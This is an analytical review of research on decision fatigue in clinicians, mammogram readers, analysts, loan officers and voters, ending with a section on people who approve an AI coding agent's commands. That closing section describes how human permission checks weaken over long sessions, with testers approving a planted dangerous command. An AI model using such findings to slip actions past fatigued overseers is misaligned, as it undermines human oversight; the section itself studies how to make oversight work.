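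These three studies agree only because the supposed easy option is different in each. Tired doctors supposedly prescribe more, tired surgeons operate less and tired nurses refer more. Even studies of painkillers point in different directions. Andersson and colleagues list, among the results consistent with decision fatigue, that doctors prescribe more opioids later in the workday and that they prescribe fewer painkillers on night shifts than on day shifts. Both findings could be true, and both could even be due to fatigue, but they give little support to a theory that can fit either more or less prescribing.

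### Why counting significant results does not settle it

Maier and colleagues systematically reviewed this literature. They searched eight databases, found 14,740 records and kept 82 papers, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers had found a significant effect in 45% of the quantitative tests for decision fatigue. These effects involved diagnosis, ordering tests, prescribing and treatment.

If there were no effect and researchers reported everything, only about 5% of tests would be significant, far fewer than the 45% observed. A small effect that was real everywhere could produce that share: with a true d of 0.20 and 170 people in each group, only about 45% of studies would find a significant effect. The 45% figure therefore doesn't show that the evidence is split almost evenly or that it narrowly counts against decision fatigue.

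Selective publication can produce the same percentage even if decision fatigue doesn't exist. If journals printed every significant result but only one in 16 null results, about 46% of the published tests would be significant. If researchers could also choose among several outcomes and several stand-ins for fatigue, so that one test in five came out significant by chance, the share would still be about 45% even if journals printed three in ten null results.

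Even if all results from medical records were reported, a significant result might reflect a real change in the patients over the day, which would appear in every clinic with the same daily rhythm. Counting significant results also gives a study of a few hundred visits as much weight as one of a few hundred thousand, and ignores the size of each effect. A few studies that can separate fatigue from other causes are therefore more informative than the percentage of results that are significant.

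### A test that fixed its predictions first

Persson and Gustav Tinghög, who had worked on the surgeon study, later joined David Andersson and Malou Lindberg in a much stricter test. Andersson and colleagues obtained records from three of the 21 regional units that run Sweden's medical helpline. They first explored 203,100 decisions from the autumns of 2019 and 2020 to find fair comparisons. They then wrote a plan, which a journal accepted in May 2024. They got access to the test data only after that. It covered 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

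After each call, a nurse rates how soon the caller needs to see somebody, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The work is repetitive but skilled. Nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, with around five minutes between calls.

The researchers tested two hypotheses:

1. Tired nurses more often give their usual rating, meaning the one that the same nurse gives most often to that type of call, such as calls about chest pain.
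2. Tired nurses give more urgent ratings on average.

The researchers derived the usual-rating hypothesis from rational inattention, because a nurse who gathers less information has to rely more on what she already expected. The prediction about urgency also follows earlier studies, which treated the cautious option as the easy one.

The researchers originally predicted that tired nurses would choose both the highest and the lowest ratings more often. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows why they dropped this prediction. Two of the reviewers were Julia Allan, who had led the Scottish study, and Mona Maier, who led the systematic review. They objected that a nurse can't drift toward extreme ratings and toward her own usual rating at the same time, unless her usual rating is extreme. They also doubted that a tired nurse would start sending ambulances to callers with moderate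 symptoms, and expected her to be only somewhat more cautious than usual. If experts disagree about the direction of an effect, it is important to settle the prediction before anyone sees the data.

#### Two comparisons

The stronger comparison uses the overlap between morning and afternoon shifts on weekdays. The morning nurses, who had started between six and nine, had on average worked for 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and handled 4.2. The computer gave each free nurse the next caller in line, so both groups drew on the same pool of callers. The same nurses worked both kinds of shift on different days, so the morning group is unlikely to have been made up of more cautious people.

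The averages show that afternoon nurses were rarely several hours into their shifts by five o'clock, although Allan and Maier had worried that they might be. The researchers also compared calls within the same half-hour, so a change in the callers during the afternoon could not easily create a difference.

The other comparison tests the effect of breaks. The researchers selected busy periods in which a nurse took at least five calls before a break of 8 to 40 minutes and at least five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls. If breaks restore people, the nurse should give less urgent ratings after the break and choose her usual rating less often.

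These rules left between 2,779 and 9,648 of the 231,076 calls for the main tests. These samples were still large enough to detect the effect the researchers were looking for, a d of 0.20, which is half of what they had found among surgeons. When they simulated an effect of that size, the overlap comparison produced conclusive evidence for it every time, and the break comparison did so about nine times out of ten.

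#### What the nurses did

The results support neither hypothesis. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 or a d above 0 is in the direction decision fatigue predicts. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, given the data and the researchers' assumptions.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Effect of the tired condition | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor for no effect |
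|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping shifts | Usual rating | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| Overlapping shifts | Urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.102 | 22 |
| Before and after breaks | Usual rating | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before and after breaks | Urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 | −0.103 to 0.020 | 48 |

Before a break, when nurses should have been more tired, they gave slightly less urgent ratings and relied slightly less on their usual ratings. In the overlap, both differences were in the predicted direction but tiny. On this scale, a d of 0.05 would mean that the morning nurses rated about one caller in 14 one step more urgently, and the top of the interval would mean only one in seven.

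The Bayes factors make the case against an effect look stronger than it is, particularly for urgency in the overlap. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects. Andersson and colleagues used an extremely wide range, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Urgency only runs from 0 to 4, so about 69% of that distribution covers impossible differences. Such a wide range fits a tiny difference badly, even if the difference is real, and this tilts the Bayes factor toward "no effect".

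With a standard deviation of 1, the factor of 22 falls to about 2.4. With a standard deviation of 0.28 points, which matches the d of 0.20 that the study was designed to detect, the data would be about 1.4 times more probable if there is an effect than if there is none. This comparison therefore can't distinguish a very small effect from no effect. An ordinary one-sided test would even have found the difference significant (p = 0.03).

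The credible intervals are a better guide because they hardly depend on this choice. All four exclude an effect of 0.20. The highest value any of them allows is about 0.10, since an odds ratio of 1.20 is also equivalent to a d of 0.10. If nurses on this helpline do become more cautious as they tire, the change is at most about half the size the researchers had looked for.

#### A pattern that looked like fatigue

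Andersson and colleagues could easily have reported the opposite. When they explored the pilot data by time of day, they found a pattern that looked like decision fatigue. In the new data, urgent ratings rose over the day, which could also have been mistaken for it. During afternoon and night shifts, nurses also seemed to give the highest rating more often after taking more calls.

The nurses sorted calls into about 200 categories, and Andersson and colleagues show that calls in the common categories arrive at different times of day. Chest pain usually needs a faster response than a sore throat, so average urgency rises with the share of calls about chest pain. They add that flat urgency throughout the day would have been just as uninformative, because tired nurses might have become more cautious while the callers became less ill.

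Allan asked why the number of calls taken would have the same problem, since nurses start at different times. The researchers answered that most nurses start within one of two or three periods, each an hour or two long, so a nurse's twentieth call still tends to come late in the day. They had considered correcting for this, but thought the overlap gave a cleaner comparison and a much bigger difference in fatigue.

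Andersson and colleagues left call length out of their main tests because fatigue could explain a change in either direction, and they found changes in both. Calls lasted about 16 seconds longer before a break than after it, but when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, morning nurses took about 15 seconds less per call than afternoon nurses. Neither interval included zero, so a researcher who made only one comparison could have reported an effect of fatigue.

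### What the Swedish test leaves open

Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one kind of work in one organisation, and that their results don't rule out a weaker effect or one that occurs only in some settings. They didn't measure how tired anyone felt, and they had to infer when shifts and breaks took place.

The nurses also used software that guided them through a caller's symptoms. It could have made decisions less tiring or left less room for a tired nurse to decide differently, but the researchers had no data on how nurses used it. Allan, who raised this possibility, mentioned that nurses on the comparable British service use such software too. If the Scottish nurses in her study also used it, software doesn't obviously explain the different results.

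A more serious problem is that most morning nurses had presumably taken their half-hour lunch and at least one shorter break by early afternoon. If breaks restore people almost completely, these nurses may not have been much more tired than the ones who had just started. Allan and colleagues found that the Scottish nurses' decisions were significantly related to the time since their last break, but not to the time since their shift began. So the better half of the Swedish test agrees with the Scottish study.

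Only the break comparison conflicts with the Scottish result, and it has its own weakness. A nurse who takes 21 calls in a shift with two or three breaks handles only five to seven calls between breaks. In a run of seven, the average position is 5 for the last five calls before a break and 3 for the first five after one. The researchers were therefore often comparing nurses who differed by only a few calls since their last break. If each call adds a little fatigue, that difference would be too small to reveal much, however large the sample.

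Fatigue could therefore still build up within an hour or two and disappear after a cup of coffee. It would matter less in practice, since ordinary breaks would limit it. The Swedish results are much harder to reconcile with the common belief that decisions get steadily worse over a working day.

Fatigue could also build up over several days. *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* raises this possibility for hospital doctors, who often work several demanding days in a row and then have time off. Comparing two shifts on the same afternoon can't detect this buildup unless one group is further into its working week. The effect of order within a day is hard to study on hospital wards because doctors there can choose which patient to see next.

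Another possibility is that people get tired but compensate. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* reports interviews with five GPs and five advanced nurse practitioners, who said they noticed decision fatigue over a shift and deliberately used strategies to keep their decisions consistent. Ten interviews can't show whether these strategies work, but if they do, clinicians could be right that long shifts tire them even though their records show no change.

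Andersson and colleagues originally concluded that general worries about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy. Allan agreed that they had made a persuasive case against fatigue as the explanation for changes over the working day, but she pointed out that the changes could still matter. If doctors treat later patients differently, those patients are no better off because the cause is boredom or low motivation rather than fatigue. In the exchange that Communications Psychology published, the researchers accepted this and added a sentence about boredom and motivation.

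### Two million visits sorted by the hour

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, May 2026) also examines time of day, using a far larger set of records. It compares doctors' decisions by the hour of the visit, across 2,012,297 visits by Israeli soldiers to 317 doctors between 2015 and 2019. It includes only days on which a doctor saw at least 20 patients between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m.

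| Decision | 8:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from some duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Referral to an emergency department | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Antibiotics for an upper respiratory infection | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Spinal X-ray for low back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Doctors treating soldiers granted sick leave about a third less often at four in the afternoon than at eight in the morning, and the average number of days they granted also fell. Gutman and colleagues suggest that doctors have less energy later in the day and default to the decision that suits the army. Antibiotic prescriptions and X-ray referrals showed no consistent trend.

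The large sample makes these percentages very precise, but it doesn't show why they change. Suppose doctors grant sick leave to 30% of soldiers who have just fallen ill and to 4% of everyone else, at every hour of the day. If the newly ill make up 32% of visits at eight o'clock and 15% at four, the rate of sick leave will fall from about 12% to 8% without any doctor changing her behaviour. If the mix of patients stays the same but doctors grant leave a third less often, the rate will fall by about the same amount, so we can't tell the two cases apart from hourly totals.

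Telling the two apart would require knowing how ill the patients were, which the army's database does not record. Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for this or for how busy the doctors were. They did adjust for each doctor's own average, which removes differences between strict and generous doctors but not differences between morning and afternoon patients.

The patients probably differed by time of day. A soldier who wakes up with a fever has good reason to go to the clinic first thing, while one with a sore knee can go later. Sick leave granted at eight in the morning also excuses a patient from more of the working day. A doctor may send more people to an emergency department at the end of the day because her clinic is about to close and she can't ask them to come back in two hours.

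The figures around lunch look more like fatigue. Between noon and one o'clock, emergency referrals returned almost to their morning level and exemptions partly recovered, though sick leave did not recover at all. But the researchers did not know when any doctor ate. They assumed that lunch fell in that hour, as is usual in the army, and there were fewer visits then. Soldiers who see a doctor during the lunch hour may be the ones who can't wait, which would explain why more of them went to an emergency department.

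Civilian and military doctors showed similar trends, even though the civilians granted more leave and exemptions. Gutman and colleagues see this as a sign that both groups are susceptible to fatigue. We would also expect similar trends if the kinds of patients changed with the hour in both groups.

The paper is also inconsistent about what effect fatigue should have. It attributes the fall in exemptions to fatigue, but its discussion of costs to the army attributes "rising exemption rates later in the day" to fatigue as well.

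In her review of the Swedish study, Allan pointed out that time of day is less misleading when the decision is nearly the same every time, such as whether to wash one's hands on entering a ward or prescribe a particular drug for a particular condition. There is no obvious reason, for example, why more patients should need a statin in the morning. Andersson and colleagues agreed that the risk of being misled depends on the setting.

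In the Israeli data, antibiotics and X-rays come closest to this, because the researchers looked only at patients with one diagnosis, and neither decision showed a trend. The 26% increase in the odds that Linder and colleagues reported would have raised the antibiotic rate from 9.7% at eight o'clock to about 12% by noon. The actual rate at noon was 9.6%, with a confidence interval from 8.6% to 10.5%. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic may record a different diagnosis to justify it, which would remove the visit from the analysis. But the study found trends only where Gutman and colleagues had grouped patients with every kind of complaint together.

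## Work in which later decisions were checked for accuracy

A clinic's records rarely show whether a prescription or referral was right. In some other jobs, later events show whether a decision was right. A woman whose mammogram was read as normal may develop breast cancer within a few years, a company reports the earnings that an analyst tried to forecast, and a borrower repays a loan or doesn't. Researchers can then test whether decisions made late in a run are worse than earlier ones, not just different.

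### From radar screens to mammograms

Reading mammograms resembles the monitoring tasks in which psychologists discovered the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces that research to radar operators in the Second World War. A 1944 Royal Air Force report found that operators searching for submarines detected fewer of them after 30 minutes, and that those searching for aircraft got worse after 45 minutes. When Mackworth gave air force observers his clock test for two hours, their detection also fell after half an hour, so he recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a stretch.

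Later experiments found the largest declines when events came quickly, or when people had to compare each event with one they remembered. To limit such declines, English rules for cervical screening require a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening require one every 20 to 30 minutes.

But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that only four of 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database had observed people doing their real jobs. The first was the wartime radar report, which gave few details of its methods. The second, a later study of 16 radar operators, found no decline. In the third, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. The fourth was a study of mammograms in Norway.

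Targets are rare in most of this work. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one in a hundred women screened in England, so nearly three-quarters of batches of 35 women would contain no detectable cancer if the cases were spread at random. According to one model of visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare because they give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they report anything, although they remain just as able to tell targets from non-targets.

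### Reversing the order for one reader

In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, and both usually go through a batch in the same order. If they become less vigilant as they go, both will be least vigilant for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the experts would catch more cancers if one of them went through the batch in reverse order.

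Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to go through it in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences was significant. Reversing the order evidently doesn't help much, but this is a weak test of whether readers get worse. Suppose each reader's chance of spotting a cancer falls steadily from 90% at the start of a batch to 80% at the end, and their misses are otherwise independent. Together, two readers would miss 2.33% of cancers when reading in the same order and 2.17% when reading in opposite orders, so reversing the order would increase detections by only about 0.2%. Even a fall from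 90% to 50% would produce an increase of only 3%, and the trial's confidence interval includes increases of up to about 5%.

The decisions of individual readers are more informative. In an unplanned analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). The proportion of women recalled by readers did fall as they went on, from 6.4% to 4.6%. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had given an earlier hint of this fall. Seven readers at one centre recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

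However, a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes. In the laboratory, the vigilance decrement usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully, so a single batch might end too soon to show all of it.

### Two hours without a break

Many readers went straight from one batch to the next, so the 2024 analysis includes runs of up to 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. Reading 200 cases took most readers more than two hours. The analysis also includes three years of follow-up, during which 2,046 women developed cancers that screening had not detected.

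Between the start of a session and the 200th case, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of cancers that readers detected did not change significantly. In signal detection terms, readers applied a stricter criterion for recall, while their discrimination stayed about the same.

The trial's design also avoids a weakness of the court and clinic studies, in which later cases may have differed from earlier ones. When two readers go through a batch in opposite directions, the women who come last for one come first for the other. Recall rates fell along the batch in both directions, so differences between the women can't explain the drop. The pattern also held among sessions of similar length, so it didn't arise just because stricter readers worked for longer.

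Taylor-Phillips and colleagues correctly conclude that there was no significant vigilance decrement, but their estimate is compatible with a modest one. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to about 8% lower odds, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher.

The Norwegian study did find a decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. The table gives their estimates at four positions in a session, and the d′ and c calculated from them.

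| Position | Cancers flagged | Healthy women correctly cleared | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 87.7% | 95.2% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists missed more cancers in later cases almost entirely because they became stricter about which women to flag. They flagged fewer women both with and without cancer, and were about as good at telling the two groups apart at the 150th case as at the 10th.

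The figures for missed cancers should be treated with some caution. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist flagged it, so the figures leave out cancers that both overlooked. They also excluded the first three cases of each session, because staff sometimes pointed out suspicious mammograms and radiologists apparently read those first. If some of the suspicious mammograms were read fourth or fifth, the later cases would contain fewer obvious cancers, and detection would fall for a reason unrelated to vigilance.

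The English and Norwegian results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Norwegian radiologists correctly flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th position and 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of 10%. The English estimate is a drop of about 8% over a similar number of readings. Both could reflect the same small shift, which was statistically significant only in the larger set of readings.

Whether the later readings are worse depends on how one weighs false alarms against missed cancers. In Norway, 100,000 readings at the 150th position would produce about 1,100 fewer false alarms than the same number at the 10th, but also about 30 fewer correctly flagged cancers. A false alarm leads to worry and further tests, while a missed cancer can be fatal, although the second reader catches some of the misses.

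The usual advice to take more breaks looks doubtful here. English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, so breaks brought back some of the false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose when to stop, with sessions of up to 200 cases. That is reasonable for a programme that already recalls too many women, but less attractive for one that misses too many cancers.

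Readers may become stricter for some reason other than fatigue. Under the theory of rational inattention, a reader who finds it harder to concentrate should also become worse at telling cases apart, and neither country's data show much of that. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal mammograms leads radiologists to expect the next one to be normal too. One could test this by adding known cancers to the second hour of a session. If expectations are responsible, readers should then go back to recalling women more readily, whereas tired readers would have no obvious reason to.

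### Forecasts by stock analysts

The clearest evidence of falling accuracy comes from stock analysts' forecasts. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts* (2018), Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues studied 386,924 forecasts of company earnings from 2002 to 2015. They compared each analyst's error with the errors of others who forecast the same company's earnings within the same 90 days. For example, if the median error is 10 cents a share, the standard deviation of the errors is 4 cents, and an analyst's error is 8 cents, her relative accuracy is (10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5.

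| Place in the day's forecasts | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Herding: forecast lies between the analyst's last one and the consensus | 27.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| Analyst reissues her previous forecast | 57.4% | 63.8% | 74.2% | 82.2% | 90.1% |
| Forecast ends in 0 or 5 | 29.5% | 29.8% | 29.7% | 31.0% | 28.3% |

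The raw averages exaggerate the decline because they compare different kinds of days. On 86% of the days in the data, the analyst issued only one forecast, and on fewer than 2% she issued five or more. An analyst who publishes a single forecast probably has something new to say about that company, while one who publishes ten may be confirming forecasts for a whole list of companies.

Hirshleifer and colleagues therefore also compared forecasts made by the same analyst on the same day. Accuracy still fell, but much less. It fell by an estimated 0.067 standard deviations for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the forecast's place in the day. That is a drop of 0.11 between the first forecast and the fifth, compared with 0.37 in the raw averages.

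The shift toward easy answers was also uneven. Within a day, moving one standard deviation along the sequence raised the chance of reissuing an old forecast by about eight percentage points, but the chance of herding by less than one. Rounding rose by a similarly small amount, and only among forecasts between $1 and $10 a share. The increase in rounding was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between companies and years.

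Reissuing suggests that accuracy could fall without fatigue. An analyst may start with the companies she has learned something about, then confirm her old figures for the rest. Her later forecasts would then be less accurate than those of colleagues who had new information. Hirshleifer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule this out, but they doubt that analysts work this way, since analysts could just as easily leave the well-informed forecasts until last. I find the explanation more plausible than they do, because clients want news quickly and confirming an old figure can wait.

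The results of the analyst study hardly changed when the researchers left out forecasts made just after a company had announced its earnings. A company's place in the order on one day didn't predict its place on another, so analysts were not following a fixed ranking. They could still have ordered their work by what they had learned that day. Choudhury and Saravanan summarise a later study of 605,835 forecasts, which also found lower accuracy after many forecasts but reported that analysts deal with important firms earlier in the day. The order is therefore partly the analyst's own choice, which makes it a poor substitute for random assignment.

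Two further results leave the cause open. The decline was no steeper in the busy days after earnings announcements or among less experienced analysts, although one might expect heavier or less familiar work to be more tiring. Investors also reacted less to an analyst's later revisions. Hirshleifer and colleagues interpret this as investors allowing for fatigue, but investors should react less to any forecast that contains less new information. In *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors*, Hirshleifer (2020) calls decision fatigue a "possible example" of bias among analysts, which seems about right to me.

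### The price of refusing a loan at midday

Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, tried to estimate the effect's financial cost. They obtained 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016. The officers were deciding whether to grant easier terms to companies that were struggling to repay, and the bank's software had already dealt with the straightforward requests. The officers each handled an average of 46 requests a day and approved 40% of them.

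For a typical request, the estimated chance of approval was 36.3% before 11 a.m. and about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 p.m. It recovered by 3 p.m. and fell again after 5 p.m. The largest drop corresponds to a d of about 0.10.

Baer and Schnall estimate that the officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had decided all of them as they did before eleven. They then used repayments over the next 12 months to estimate what those refusals had cost:

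1. Among companies with similar recorded risks, those with an approved request were more likely to repay.
2. Applying that difference to the 569 requests gives about 32 more loans repaid.
3. Weighting each loan's higher chance of repayment by its size gives $509,023 for the month.

The total depends heavily on large loans. It comes to nearly $16,000 for each extra loan repaid, when the median balance was only $3,570.

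The estimate is probably also too high, because an officer may approve companies that look healthier in ways the bank's ratings do not capture. In that case, some of the difference in repayment reflects good selection, and approving the refused companies would have helped less. The calculation also leaves out what the bank gives up when it grants easier terms. About 40% of the 569 companies repaid despite the refusal, so for some 230 loans the bank would have made a concession and gained nothing.

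The case for fatigue is weaker still because Baer and Schnall sorted decisions by time of day rather than by how many an officer had already made. The bank did not record breaks, and officers usually had lunch between one and three. Baer and Schnall call refusal the default because it was the more common answer, but they counted counterproposals as refusals, and a counterproposal may take more work than an approval.

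Even if the reported loss is taken at face value, it comes from a stricter approval criterion at midday. Overall, 52.6% of the approved companies repaid, as did 38.7% of the refused ones. We would need to compare that gap at different hours to find out whether the ability to tell which companies would repay also declined, just as we would need to compare reoffending among the parole judges' prisoners.

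### The same question lower down the ballot

Voting has no correct answer, but long ballots allow an unusually clean test of whether a decision's position in a sequence affects it. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) used the fact that the same contest appears further down the ballot in places with more local issues to vote on. Neither voters nor officials put the easy questions first, so the comparison is fair as long as voters in places with many local issues would not have voted differently anyway.

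Voters who had faced more decisions were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or choose the candidate at the top of the list. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this "choice fatigue" there would be 8% fewer abstentions, and that 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. A small shift can matter when results are close, but the second figure doesn't measure whether the voters chose badly. Abstaining may be sensible for someone who knows little about the question.

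However, being at the top of the ballot made essentially no difference to the approval of California propositions between 1958 and 2012.

### Which features of the work go with a decline

The effects in these jobs are small, and most are changes in what people accept. The table converts the shifts to Cohen's d.

| Work | Comparison | Shift in what people accept (d) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
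| English mammograms | Start of session v. 200th case | 0.21 (fewer recalls) | No measurable loss of discrimination |
| Norwegian mammograms | 10th v. 150th case | 0.13 (fewer women flagged) | d′ from 2.83 to 2.82 |
| Loan requests | Before 11 a.m. v. 1 to 2 p.m. | 0.10 (fewer approvals) | Not separated from the stricter criterion |
| Earnings forecasts | 1st v. 5th on the same day | 0.08 (more herding) | 0.11 standard deviations less accurate |

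Only the analysts became measurably less accurate, and they also had the most freedom to choose the order of their work. The mammogram readers had no such loss, in a trial that could rule out differences between early and late cases. So the best-controlled evidence on accuracy gives little support to the idea that skill declines over a couple of hours.

Rare targets are associated with missed detections in the laboratory and with a stricter criterion in mammography. The criterion can also shift without rare targets, as it did among loan officers and voters, who were not looking for anything rare.

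Monotony alone does not seem to be enough to reduce discrimination. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes reading mammograms as repetitive and "frequently intellectually unchallenging", yet readers kept their discrimination for two hours. They could look at each image for as long as they needed and stop when they liked, unlike Mackworth's observers, who had only a moment to see each jump of the clock hand. Among 22 baggage screeners at an international airport, a decline appeared only when the bags came quickly, which also suggests that time pressure matters more than monotony.

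The clearest feature these tasks share is an easy default. An analyst can reissue an old figure, a radiologist can move on to the next image, and a voter can leave a box blank. In each case, people chose the default more often later on. That pattern fits fatigue, but it would also appear if people dealt first with the cases that needed action, as the analysts may have done.

Lack of feedback could contribute too, since a person who never learns of a mistake has little reason to correct a drifting standard. These studies can't show how much it matters, because analysts, loan officers and mammogram readers all learn the outcome, if at all, long after moving on to other cases. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of readers the right answer after each case and see whether their standard still drifts.

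## People reviewing AI outputs: what has been measured

People who check an AI system's work often go through a long run of mostly sound items, with approval as the easy default and little feedback about mistakes, so they might become less careful as they go. But studies that measure the quality of their decisions at each point in a session are hard to find. Most studies report approval rates, comments or agreement between reviewers, averaged over weeks or months. The most direct measurement comes from a company that makes the AI under review. None of the studies discussed here included people who compare pairs of model answers, a common job in training AI systems.

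### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way these requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

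That drop corresponds to a d of about 0.75, more than twice the effect of half an hour's hard concentration in the laboratory. Unlike most court and clinic records, the experiment had a known right answer. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

Suppose careful testers block 17% of dangerous commands and spend 30 seconds on each prompt, while hasty ones block 5% and spend 10 seconds. If the dangerous command appears ten minutes into the session, the careful testers will have seen 20 prompts and the hasty ones 60. The results would look just like Anthropic's, even though nobody had become less careful. Choosing the command's position at random would largely prevent this, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position.

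Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we can't tell whether their discrimination worsened or their criterion shifted. In everyday use, people reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands throughout, their d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, a severe loss of discrimination. If their rejection rate for safe commands instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, their d′ stayed at 0.93, and they only began to require more evidence before rejecting a command.

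Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain only about 40 of the 910 dangerous commands the testers missed. They would still have missed about 870 if they had all done as well as the early group. Most of them approved a clearly dangerous command for some reason other than a long session, perhaps because they had nothing to lose in a test environment.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. An independent team could cheaply repeat the experiment, showing the commands in random order and counting how many safe ones people block.

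The 97% approval rate in everyday use could reflect careful review, because if 98% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of them. The company instead takes the rate as a further sign that many people click without reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they are willing to object when they see a reason. They may reject plans more often than commands because plans contain more to object to, or because they find plans more interesting and read them more closely. Neither rate measures how a person's decisions change over a session.

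### People who label text

People label text to train and test language models. This work resembles reviewing AI outputs because it is long and repetitive, even when people wrote the texts.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) checked for drift in annotators' judgments by showing them some items twice without telling them. Two people labelled examples of a figure of speech from research papers, in random order, judging among other things whether each was annoying. Of the 80 repeated items, one annotator gave 61 the same label both times and the other gave 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and neither direction was significantly more common.

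The second annotator used "annoying" more often later. For papers from 2026, the rate rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. But they labelled the two batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each. A researcher who compared only the first half of the labels with the second would have seen the rate nearly double and could have blamed fatigue. The other annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the items.

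Two annotators are too few for a general conclusion. They could also have become more erratic even though the rate stayed flat. A test for that would need to check whether they changed their answers to repeated items more often when the repeats came late in a session.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a much larger change. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The researchers measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh and last. With five labels, that means any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

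The researchers also looked for "autopilot" labelling, in which a person keeps giving the same label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, most consistently for two of the students. However, a careful annotator also produces runs. If the tweets come in random order with the finished dataset's mix of labels, the average run should be about 1.6. It would be about 1.8 in a batch where 55% of tweets had one label, 35% another and 10% a third. The longer runs could therefore reflect a change in the tweets, or in where the students drew the line between negative and neutral.

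The work also lasted from March to late May, with nights and whole days between sessions, so tiredness from one stretch of work can't easily explain a decline over ten weeks. The sharpest fall, between the fourth and fifth batches, came when the students had tests and assignments due. Speed doesn't explain the decline either, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable.

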